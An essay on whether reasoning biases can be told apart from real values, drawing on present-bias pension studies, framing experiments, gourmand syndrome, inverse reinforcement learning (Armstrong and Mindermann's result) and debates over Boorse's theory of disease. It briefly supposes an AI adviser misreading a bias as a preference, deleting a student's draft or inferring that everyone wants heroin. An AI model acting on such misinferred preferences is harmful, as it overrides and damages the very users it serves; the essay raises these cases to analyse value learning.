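# Can a reasoning bias be told apart from a real value without relying on values?

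## The question and the cases used to test it

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement or choice that makes people repeatedly go wrong in the same direction. Psychologists and economists have described many biases since the 1970s, and software that advises people now has to deal with them. An AI system built to serve its user must work out what she wants, mostly from her words and choices. Some of those choices express what she cares about, and others are mistakes. The system will help her do things she does not want if it treats her mistakes as wishes, and it will override her if it treats her wishes as mistakes.

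A 35-year-old user asks an AI adviser to look after her budget. Each January she says she will start paying into a pension in the spring, and each spring she spends the money on travel. The adviser could remind her, argue with her, or offer to move the money into a pension on payday. It could also drop the subject and find her cheaper flights. Perhaps she has a bias towards the present and keeps failing to do something she wants to do. Or perhaps she cares more about her thirties than her seventies, and her promise is only a New Year convention. The question is whether facts about her behaviour, her brain, her evolutionary past or what most people do can settle which explanation is right, or whether somebody, at some point, has to judge what is good for her.

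### Values, biases and norms

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake, as opposed to a means, a habit or a slip. If someone would give up travel once she could get the same rest at home, travel is a means and rest is the value. A bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from some standard, and the dispute is over what supplies that standard. A norm is any standard of correctness.

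Some norms don't depend on what is good for anyone. Suppose the user believes that £50 a month for thirty years comes to £200,000 before interest, when it comes to £18,000. The adviser can establish the error with a calculator, without knowing what makes her life go well, and she would be just as wrong if the belief made her happy. Similarly, a patient who overrates his chances of recovery is mistaken even if he sleeps better for it, though whether to tell him is a question about what is good for him.

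Preferences are harder to assess, because they are not obviously true or false. Wanting to spend at thirty-five rather than at seventy does not describe the world, so it cannot be inaccurate. It may rest on a false belief, such as that the state pension will cover her rent, and then the adviser can correct the belief and see whether she still wants the same thing. But if she has the figures right and still wants to travel, her choice can be called an error only by some standard other than truth.

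A value-free criterion would be a test for error that someone could state, choose over other tests, and apply without judging what is good or bad. It may rely on norms such as truth, but not on a view of how a person ought to live.

### The comparison with disorder

Philosophers of medicine have debated for decades what makes a condition of body or mind a disorder. Ereshefsky (2009), in *Defining ‘health’ and ‘disease’*, sorts their answers into naturalism, on which biology alone settles the matter, normativism, on which the label reflects a value judgement, and hybrids of the two. The dispute is a fair model for the one about bias because both ask when a human state has gone wrong, and not merely when it is unusual or unwelcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes a tendency among recent philosophers to see disease concepts as combining an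 empirical judgement about physiology with a normative one about behaviour or well-being, and the same could be said of most talk about bias. A finding of bias also has consequences for the person, since it can prompt correction much as a diagnosis can prompt treatment.

The comparison between bias and disorder fails in two places. First, disorder concerns parts and mechanisms. Christopher Boorse, the best-known naturalist, defines normal function as the typical contribution of a "part or process" to survival and reproduction, so what fails is a liver or some system in the brain. Bias concerns judgements and choices, which can go wrong even when every part works as it should, as when people with healthy eyes see visual illusions. Second, reasoning has standards of its own, including truth, whereas a liver has none, since nothing it does is false. This gives a factual account of bias better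 prospects than a factual account of disorder, so naturalism might succeed for some biases even if it fails for disorder.

### Four tests

Values can influence the wording of a criterion of error, the choice of that criterion over others, and the decision to act on its result.

A criterion's wording is the easiest thing to check. In *Time's Influence*, a review of time-related biases, Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026) describe present bias as a tendency to prefer immediate rewards even to much larger future ones. They add that it often leads to decisions "not aligned with their best interests". An experimenter could measure the tendency, but measuring the misalignment requires first defining a person's best interests. The *content* test checks whether a criterion can be stated without terms like "best interests".

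A criterion can pass that test and still have been chosen because of a value judgement. Consider two criteria that contain no value words, "an error is any choice that fewer than one person in twenty would make" and "an error is any choice that lowers the number of one's surviving children". In a monastery town, where celibacy is common, the second counts a monk's celibacy as an error and the first does not, so someone has to choose between them. A criterion passes the *selection* test if facts alone favour it over its rivals. Ereshefsky argues against Boorse that biologists describe many states of organisms, including eating for its own sake and non-reproductive sex, and that nothing in biology singles out survival and reproduction as the goal.

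The *authority* test asks whether a criterion's verdict gives a reason to correct the person. Ereshefsky borrows an example from a 1993 article by Hesslow, in which a driver tells her mechanic that her car is defective because a friend's car of the same model accelerates faster. The mechanic replies that the valves are just adjusted differently. They don't need to settle whether the car is defective, because all that matters is that she wants it to go faster. The example can also be reversed, so that the mechanic correctly finds that the car departs from the factory specification, but the owner likes it as it is. His finding then gives him no reason to adjust the valves. A criterion that fails the authority test may still be value-free, but it is no use to an adviser, because learning that the user is in "error" gives the adviser no reason to act.

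A criterion passes the *fit* test if it classifies the clear cases correctly. Some such check is necessary because a criterion can avoid value terms and still be useless, as with "an error is any choice made on a Tuesday". But someone has to decide which cases are clear, and if that judgment already rests on values, so does the test. Theorists of disease face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conservatives, who let the everyday concept constrain the theory, from revisionists, who would amend the everyday concept as inquiry goes on. A revisionist about bias can accept one or two misclassified cases, but one who dismisses every such case is probably no longer describing bias.

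### Four cases

Many people put off saving, as the user does. For *Defined Contribution Pensions* (2002), Choi, Laibson and colleagues surveyed employees of a large American food company in January 2001 and matched 195 usable replies to records of what each person paid into the company's 401(k), a workplace retirement account. On average, respondents thought they should be saving 13.9% of their income. Out of every 100, 68 said they saved too little, 24 of those 68 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and 3 of those 24 did so within four months. The complaint had some basis, since those who said they saved too little paid in 5.8% of their income on average, compared with 9.0% for those who thought their rate was about right. But Choi and colleagues call the data hard to interpret because it is not clear what people mean when they say they save too little or intend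 to save more.

Economists distinguish plain impatience from present bias by how a person discounts delayed pleasures. In the standard model, an impatient person discounts a future pleasure by the same proportion for each month of delay. She may save nothing, but her plans don't change as the date approaches. If she prefers a larger, later pleasure to a smaller, earlier one when both are far off, she still prefers it when they are near. A present-biased person applies an extra discount to everything that is not happening now. If that discount is 30% and there is no ordinary discounting, a pleasure worth 12 next month is worth 8.4 to her today, so she chooses a pleasure worth 10 today instead. A month earlier, both pleasures would have been in the future, so she would have compared 7 with 8.4 and chosen to wait. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a lecture slide deck, includes "Next month, I'll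 start saving for retirement" among the things that a planner whose preferences are consistent over time would never say.

The reversal is a fact about her, but the arithmetic does not show whether the patient ranking or the one she acts on is the mistake. Economists who estimate the welfare losses from present bias have to decide which ranking measures her welfare. *Present Bias Unconstrained* (2025) finds that these losses can be large, so the choice matters.

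Inertia makes the case even harder to judge. Choi and colleagues studied three companies that began to enrol new staff automatically but let them opt out, and found that participation after six months rose from 26–43% to 86–96%. It is hard to believe that so many people's concern for their old age depended on a form. Inertia can also keep people at a high saving rate. In the plan that *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate* examines, a quarter of employees were still at the 12% default a year after joining, although the employer matched only contributions above 12%, which probably made it a poor rate for them. A default does not settle what people want in the long run either. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2022) point to growing evidence that automatic enrolment has only a modest average effect over the long term, and in their model people with enough present bias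 undo the gain before they retire. People who had always wanted the money sooner might well do the same.

One version of the case comes close to plain error. Choi and Laibson (2020), in *Suboptimal Saving in 401(k) Plans*, studied employees whose employer matched some of their contributions and who could withdraw from the account without penalty. For these employees, contributing less than the employer would match is a dominated choice, meaning that another available option is better however little they care about old age. They could contribute more, collect the match and then withdraw money. Half of them still contributed too little and gave up matching money averaging 1.3% of their pay. Telling them this did not raise their contributions. To call their choice an error, we have to assume that they prefer more money to less and that the match is worth the paperwork to them, but these are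 far smaller assumptions than one about how to weigh youth against age.

In the next case, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group, of 152, chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. Another group, of 155, read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. They chose between a programme under which 400 people would die for certain and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure option. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Different people answered the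 two versions, but if the groups were alike, the 50-point gap implies that at least half of them would have switched with the wording.

Tversky and Kahneman hold that rational choices should not reverse in this way, much as the relative height of two mountains should not change when the observer moves. But a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, in which case the two versions are not quite the same problem. Adam Oliver, of the London School of Economics, argues that when choices are inconsistent, a planner cannot tell which one is the error, and that the people who made them may not regard either as an error.

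That defence is harder to make for another problem in the same article. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to consider two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of the 150, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is better whatever happens. When another 86 people were shown the combined odds and amounts, all of them chose the better pair.

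The third case comes from the debate over disorder. In 1997 the psychologist Marianne Regard and the neurologist Theodor Landis described patients who developed a passion for fine food after brain damage. They assessed 723 patients with known or suspected single lesions and found the condition in 36, of whom 34 had a lesion in the right anterior part of the brain, according to *Gourmand Syndrome*, the American Academy of Neurology's news release on the study. One of them, a political journalist who had been an average eater until his stroke, gave up his job and became a columnist on fine dining. Raloff (1997) reported in *Patients savor this brain disorder* that none of the patients wanted a cure. The passion lasted through eight years of follow-up.

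Ereshefsky cites the condition as a standard objection to naturalism. The brain tissue is dysfunctional, yet people do not call the result a disease, because being a gourmet does the patient no harm. The condition is an equal problem for a theory of bias, because the journalist's love of food has a cause that nobody would choose, yet he treated it as people usually treat their values, by building a career on it.

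Other patients fared less well. Gallo, Gámiz and colleagues (2014), in *Taste and olfactory status in a gourmand with a right amygdala lesion*, describe a marathon runner who at 42 lost interest in running and became keen on restaurants, driving abroad just to have dinner. Doctors later found a tumour pressing on his right temporal lobe. He became a well-known food critic and gained 50 kg. At 58 he had radiosurgery for remaining tumour tissue, and a month later fine food bored him. His wife thought he seemed a different person. An adviser who served him throughout would have met at least two sets of wishes, and he had damaged brain tissue both before and after the change. In some patients it is harder to see a new value. Bansal, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Gourmand-Like Syndrome With Sugar Preference Following Parieto-Occipital Metastasis*, report a persistent craving for sugar in a person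 with dementia whose cancer had spread to the brain.

One non-clinical case is a hypothetical woman who gives a tenth of her income to buy mosquito nets for families in a country she will never visit, even though this means going without things she and her children would enjoy. Most people give less. On a common evolutionary account, concern for others developed among relatives and neighbours who could return a favour, and hers extends well beyond them. Few people would call her concern a mistake, and she would defend it. Someone might even say that everyone else is biased, because they would run into the road for a child in front of them but do almost nothing for one on another continent. A critic who thinks she gives too much and an admirer who thinks others give too little could agree about every payment she has made.

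## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from value

Computer scientists face a general form of the dispute over the mosquito nets when they want a machine to infer a person's goals from her behaviour. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

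The method already has large commercial uses. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how engineers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimate improved route quality by 16–24%.

To infer travellers' preferences from their trips, the engineers have to assume that travellers choose fairly well. Under this assumption, if a driver takes the coast road when the motorway is quicker, the view must be worth the extra minutes to her. Researchers often loosen the assumption by treating people as Boltzmann-rational, which means that they make random mistakes but take better actions more often than worse ones. But a bias produces systematic mistakes. A driver who never remembers that the coast road floods will make the same mistake on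 every wet day, and the method will treat this as a preference for flooded roads.

Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, even when a person chooses perfectly. Rawat and Rust count eleven unknowns in a problem with two situations and two actions, covering the person's rewards, her beliefs about what each action leads to, and how much she discounts the future. A complete record of how often she takes each action in each situation supplies only two numbers. Rawat and Rust also show that a reward equal to the logarithm of each action's probability fits any behaviour perfectly. An action she takes 90% of the time then scores −0.11, and one she takes 10% of the time scores −2.30. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by watching her in a new environment. They cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to fix the rewards up to a constant, if the actions' consequences differ enough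 between them. But the proof assumes the observer already knows how she chooses.

### Splitting a person into planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn without that knowledge. They split a person into two parts, a reward and a planner. The reward, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner, p, turns a reward into a policy, π, which is a rule for what to do in every state. The planner includes all her good sense and all her biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with her policy if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer knows her policy perfectly, which no real observer does. He can predict what she would do in any state, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing.

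They prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy π and every reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. So a person's behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

Suppose the user with the budget faces two states: January, when she decides what to do with the spring's money, and spring, when she has it. In each state she can choose pension or travel, and the states alternate whatever she chooses. She chooses pension in January and travel in spring. At least five pairs are compatible with this policy.

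| Reading | Reward for pension and travel | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Failing saver | 1 and 0 in both seasons | Takes the better action in January and the worse one in spring |
| Happy traveller | 0 and 1 in both seasons | Takes the worse action in January and the better one in spring |
| Indifferent | 0 and 0 in both seasons | Ignores the reward and always does what she does |
| Greedy | 1 and 0 in January, 0 and 1 in spring | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
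| Anti-greedy | −1 and 0 in January, 0 and −1 in spring | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All five explanations predict pension in January and travel in spring, every year. The adviser began with two of them, the failing saver and the happy traveller. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the other three, which they call degenerate, for any policy. They write them as (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), where R_π is a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. In the first, the woman is indifferent and makes no mistakes because nothing matters to her. In the second, she is greedy and again makes none, since at each moment she wants exactly what she does. In the third, she is anti-greedy and every decision is a mistake. The number of mistakes attributed to her can therefore range from none to all of her decisions, even though her behaviour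 is the same.

Adding more states would not help, because each degenerate pair can be extended to match whatever she does in a new state. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore regard this ambiguity as worse than the familiar kind, which shrinks as the observer sees more environments.

The ambiguity matters because the best way to help a person can differ substantially between the reward functions compatible with her behaviour. To show this, Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines whose reward signal is corrupted. A policy's regret is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward this policy earns. Whatever policy an AI follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. By Theorem 1, the person's behaviour cannot rule out that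 reward function.

In the example, suppose the adviser controls the spring money. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when one use of the money is worth 1 to her, the other is worth −1, and the adviser picks the wrong one. Always paying into the pension and always booking flights both risk a regret of 2. Tossing a coin yields 0 on average, so the average regret is 1 in either case. This is half the maximum, and the adviser cannot guarantee a lower regret.

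### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Theorem 1 would not surprise a statistician, since infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Scientists choose among such curves by preferring simple ones, but *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) argues that the same preference does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward. In the reviews NeurIPS published alongside the paper, one reviewer named this failure of simplicity as the main new contribution and noted that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the regret bound.

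Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. An observer who favours simplicity in this sense gives each explanation a starting probability that halves with every extra binary digit in its shortest program.

A program for the simplest compatible pair needs only one more short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, to become a program for the policy. A few more short instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example "give a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, then take the action with the highest reward". If all these added instructions have a total length of c, each degenerate pair is at most c longer than the simplest pair, so the degenerate pairs are among the simplest explanations of what she does.

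A similar argument shows that we cannot use simplicity to tell a reward from its opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. Reversing the failing saver gives a reward of −1 for the pension and 0 for travel, with a planner that takes the worse action in January and the better one in spring. This is the happy traveller with 1 subtracted from every reward, which doesn't change her preferences. So the two explanations an adviser would take seriously are negatives of each other, apart from that constant, and their descriptions are about equally long.

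These results are less absolute than Theorem 1 and the regret bound, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which "0" stands for the failing saver and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if it can carry out their constructions in code of length at most c, and they prove the results for such languages. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but it is hard to think of a useful one in which a minus sign, or a search for the largest number in a list, needs a long program.

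The size of c still matters. Ten bits correspond to odds of about a thousand to one, so a prior could in principle strongly favour one reading over its mirror image. But it might favour the wrong one, and because both readings predict the same acts, observing behaviour would not change the odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements of rationality, is much more complex than the simplest pairs. They argue for this claim, their Conjecture 9, but do not prove it. If it is true, a preference for simplicity counts against the sensible pair, and if it is false, the preference merely fails to single that pair out, so the claim in their paper's title does not depend on the conjecture.

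Armstrong and Mindermann begin their case for the conjecture with the detail that a full account of human error would need. Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But much of this detail is already in the policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann need to show that the sensible pair contains more. They point out that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people disagree about the rational answer to some well-known choice problems and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. A particular split of a person into wants and mistakes therefore carries information about whoever made it. They add that people have looked for a simple recipe for making this split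 for thousands of years without finding one. The NeurIPS reviewer complained that an earlier draft had assumed this complexity without justifying it, then found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The argument makes it plausible that many sensible-looking splits exist, but it doesn't exclude a short recipe for one of them.

Physical theories can also have rivals that no observation could rule out, so a sceptic might say that the argument would undermine physics too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, answers this with an imaginary rival to general relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. It points out that an engineer could use either theory and get the same predictions. Rival readings of a person also predict the same behaviour, but the reading an AI acts on determines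 whether it pays into her pension or books her flights.

### Why people still agree about each other's mistakes

People make these judgements every day and often agree. If a man gets drunk and knocks over a friend's dresser, almost nobody concludes he planned it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, which include beliefs about which rewards people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational.

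Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They also argue from probability that, to say how likely a policy is given a reward, an observer has to consider every planner and weight each by its prior probability, which the observer cannot get from behaviour.

The comparison with Hume is loose, because what someone wants may be a plain fact about her, and "people usually do what gets them what they want" may be true or false whatever anyone thinks is good. The theorem shows that behaviour cannot supply the missing assumption, but other facts might. Agreement doesn't show that the shared assumptions are right, since people with similar brains and upbringings could all be wrong in the same way. A reader of the blog post pointed out that people who try heroin tend to behave as if they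 want it, so an AI might infer that everyone wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake. Almost everyone would reject this inference, even though they and the AI can agree about what everyone does.

### Speech, brain data and the cost of computation

An adviser cannot solve the problem by asking the user what she values, because the formal setting treats speech as behaviour, and her January promise is already part of her policy. An adviser who trusts her promises over her spending assumes that her planner works better when she talks than when she spends. This may well be true. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values shift with the order of the questions and that people are partly blind to their own biases. The assumption therefore needs limits, and the adviser cannot work out those limits from her words alone.

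Knowledge of the mechanism is a better candidate for separating bias from value, because two machines can behave identically but work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, three kings and two tens, and Bob, who has been betting with great confidence, can beat it only if he holds the other two tens. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may have exactly the opposite reward, wanting to lose to flatter Bob because she is in love with him, and have judged from his manner that he has the tens.

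If Alice were a program, a reader could inspect her code. The money-lover's code estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The code of the Alice who wants Bob estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. So facts about the mechanism can distinguish explanations that fit the same behaviour, and this is the most serious limit on what Armstrong and Mindermann have shown. They reply that the reader must already know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning, and the variables in a brain have no labels. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised the same difficulty in a comment to Armstrong, asking whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that turns a snapshot of it into beliefs, preferences and biases. Similarly, the gourmand patients' doctors could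 find the lesion on a scan but could not see there whether the love of food was a value or a symptom.

Another objection is that the degenerate pairs are short to write but slow to run. In the example, the greedy planner does twice the work because it has to check both actions and consult the policy each time. A prior that also penalised computing time might therefore count against it. But the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy itself, so it would avoid this penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the greedy and anti-greedy pairs would avoid it too if the planner can read the reward's code and take a shortcut. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in January and greedy in spring. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider treating biases as the best use of limited computing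 power, but object that this would assume human goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

### Learning biases and rewards together

If behaviour cannot separate the planner from the reward, researchers have to add something, and several teams have tested how little is enough. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An AI that attributed this to a strong preference for immediate rewards might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn the planner from simulated people moving around a grid, instead of choosing a bias in advance.

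"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone cannot distinguish someone who always maximises a reward from someone who always minimises its opposite, because both behave the same way. The paper therefore also assumes either that people are close to optimal or that the researcher knows the true reward in some of the tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracy as a planner reduced performance by far more than this improvement.

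A known bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever prize she prefers, so an observer cannot infer her goals from her route. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she values more.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer reward directly from behaviour. The training set had 1,280 simulated robot tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with the true reward. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer. A robot trained on the true rewards scored 0.903, and methods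 that imitated the gestures scored zero or less. The network also worked when demonstrators reached for systematically wrong places, as long as the distortion could be undone. On the grid tasks of Shah and colleagues, it came close to the maximum score for every simulated bias.

The labels show the sign of the reward, which behaviour alone cannot. The method then works only if people behave the same way after training as they did during it. In a simulator, the programmer knows the true reward because he wrote it. For a woman choosing between a pension and travel, somebody would first have to label enough cases correctly, and to do that they would already need the distinction between bias and value that the adviser is trying to learn.

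We can sometimes infer what a player wants from the rules of a game. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that a server wants to win the game. They set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and placed some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take. Under these assumptions, a player's choice of where to serve reveals what she believes about her chances. The assumption that she wants to win is modest, but it would be false for a player who was paid to lose.

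In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues also took the reward as known and estimated what drivers fail to notice. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid who differed in how readily they overlooked ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 journeys per driver, they recovered the tendencies to overlook ice and cones well, but the tendency to overlook parked cars less well. They then simulated 215 drivers in ten real road scenes and recovered their biases from 80 journeys per driver, about twelve minutes of driving in total.

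Banerjee and colleagues also gave standard inverse reinforcement learning 100 journeys by a driver who tended to overlook ice. The method could explain why the driver drove on ice only by a reward for doing so, by randomness or by impatience, and none of these fitted well. The driver it reconstructed was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to arrive. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which lets the observer choose any planner, whereas the standard method allowed only a noisy version of a fully attentive one. Banerjee and colleagues chose the list of possible biases in advance and left the problem of learning biases and rewards together to future work.

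A researcher can also limit the size of the error without specifying its kind. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a maximum for how far each demonstrator can be from optimal, and keep only the rewards that respect every limit. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error of the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the error of a standard method fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, a language model learned arithmetic from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools. The learned score was higher for the best answer than for a nearly right one 70.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the standard method.

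Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance. This helps little in the pension case. To set the limit, the adviser would need to know how badly the user manages her money by her own standards, and if it knew that, it would already know a good deal about whether she is a failing saver.

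Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume instead that people improve. Their example is someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers. If her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, an observer can find her best action by assuming that her latest choice is right. But they prove that he can't, in general, learn how much better that action is than the alternatives. They can guarantee that he will learn this only if she follows the Boltzmann formula and her own estimates converge on her true rewards. Under either model, an observer would infer that a user who had spent the money on travel for thirty springs wants to travel, because both models assume that mistakes fade with experience, and he would therefore take a bias that never fades for a preference.

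## Error as departure from what is typical

If an observer cannot tell from one person's choices which of them are mistakes, he might compare her with other people. The simplest criterion is to count a judgement or choice as an error if few people would make it. He can apply this criterion with only a survey, without any view about what is good for anyone.

Disease cannot be defined as departure from what is typical. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, points out that red hair is rare but healthy, while tooth decay is unhealthy even though nearly everyone has it. Rarity does not define errors in reasoning either. If only one student in a class of thirty solves a problem, the correct answer is the rare one, and a mistake that the whole class makes is still a mistake. Very high intelligence is about as rare as very low intelligence, so rarity alone cannot show which is the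 defect.

### Boorse's theory of disease

Boorse kept the statistics but applied them to how well each part of the body does its job. His account, now known as the biostatistical theory, compares a patient with a reference class, which must be "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". In practice, this means people of one sex and one age group. Being unable to walk therefore means something is wrong with an adult but not with a baby, because babies typically can't walk.

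Within that class, the normal function of a part is whatever it typically contributes to the individual's survival and reproduction. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps keep people alive, so only the pumping is its function. Boorse defines function by what parts typically do now, whereas some other naturalists define it by what natural selection favoured them for.

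A person is healthy if every part is ready to perform all its normal functions with at least typical efficiency when needed. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below the typical level. A distance runner's unusually strong heart is not a disease, because it works better than is typical. A haemophiliac who never gets cut still has a disease, because their blood would not clot normally if they were cut.

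This definition has trouble with conditions that everyone shares. If polluted air irritates everybody's lungs, irritated lungs are typical and nobody falls below the norm. Boorse therefore also counted limitations on functional ability caused by environmental agents as diseases, and defined health as the absence of disease in this wider sense.

Boorse presents disease as a theoretical concept, so a doctor can establish that a condition is a disease without deciding whether it is bad or whether anyone should treat it. Cowpox is a disease, though catching it could save someone's life during a smallpox epidemic. So is short-sightedness, even if a man might be glad of it because it kept him out of the infantry. Being short can make someone's life worse than a minor allergy does, yet only the allergy is a disease. Doctors also treat conditions that they do not regard as diseases, as when they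 prescribe contraceptives.

The theory also explains some distinctions that a list of unwelcome conditions would not. Haemophilia is a disease and the inability to regrow a lost leg is not, because human blood typically clots and human legs do not typically grow back.

### The choice of reference class

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, disputes the claim that this theory is free of values. She argues that whether someone's organs work normally depends on the class of people a doctor compares them with, and that no empirical fact determines which classes are appropriate. She concludes that the facts alone do not determine who has a disease.

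What counts as normal depends on the class used for comparison. A man with a damaged liver may be quite normal compared with other heavy drinkers. Boorse does not allow heavy drinkers as a reference class, but he can't exclude them on the ground that their livers are diseased, because he needs a reference class to establish what is diseased.

To defend her other premise, Kingma examines Boorse's definition word by word. If "natural" means common, short-sighted people count as a natural class and queen bees do not. If a class has to be uniform or have a genetic basis, people with Down's syndrome qualify just as men do. Anyone who appeals to what natural selection maintains would have to explain why sickle-cell anaemia, which selection also maintains, is a disease.

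She then imagines a rival theory, XST, which is the same as Boorse's except that it also sorts people by sexual orientation. Boorse compares a gay man with men in general and classifies homosexuality as a disease, because it interferes with typical reproductive function. He accepts this result but denies that it makes homosexuality bad or in need of treatment. XST compares the same man with other gay men, so he counts as normal. Whether homosexuality is a disease therefore depends on which theory we use, and Kingma argues that no empirical fact determines which one we should use.

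Boorse had already answered a similar objection to his choice of survival and reproduction as goals. Choosing to build a house of wood rather than concrete is evaluative, he wrote in 1997, but that does not make the concepts of wood and concrete evaluative. Medicine might have concerned itself with something other than disease, and it would still be a fact who has a disease. Kingma accepts the point about concepts but thinks it supports less than Boorse claimed. Once somebody has fixed the classes, a doctor can apply the theory without further value judgements. But people wanted the theory to settle whether contested conditions are diseases, and whoever fixed the classes had already settled that. Boorse's reply shows that his theory passes the content test, while Kingma's objection concerns selection.

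A factual rule for choosing the classes would answer Kingma directly. Wiśniewski (2012), in *A note on being healthy*, proposed accepting a natural class only if its shared features do not lower its members' prospects of survival or reproduction compared with the whole species. This rule excludes heavy drinkers. Kingma (2012), in a reply also called *A note on being healthy*, objected that it also excludes men, since they die younger than women in nearly all societies. If the rule ignores small reductions, it admits people with colds. If it excludes only features that themselves cause the reduction, it can admit diabetics under the description "people with glucose in their urine", because the glucose in their urine does not itself harm them.

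In 2014 Boorse offered an analogy with the word "mare". One theory might define a mare as an adult female horse and another as an adult female mammal, and we can tell without consulting our values that the first is right. Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, defends naturalism but finds this reply too quick. Anyone who knows English knows what a mare is, but knowing English does not settle whether a contested condition is a disease. If doctors' usage settles it, a critic can say that their usage reflects their values.

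Werkhoven's own defence is stronger. A philosopher can test a definition of disease against clear cases without making the definition circular, just as a theorist of causation starts from clear examples of causes. The clear cases don't have to rest on values either, since people sometimes welcome a disease or disapprove of a healthy condition. Boorse's theory is also simpler than a rival theory that adds an extra class.

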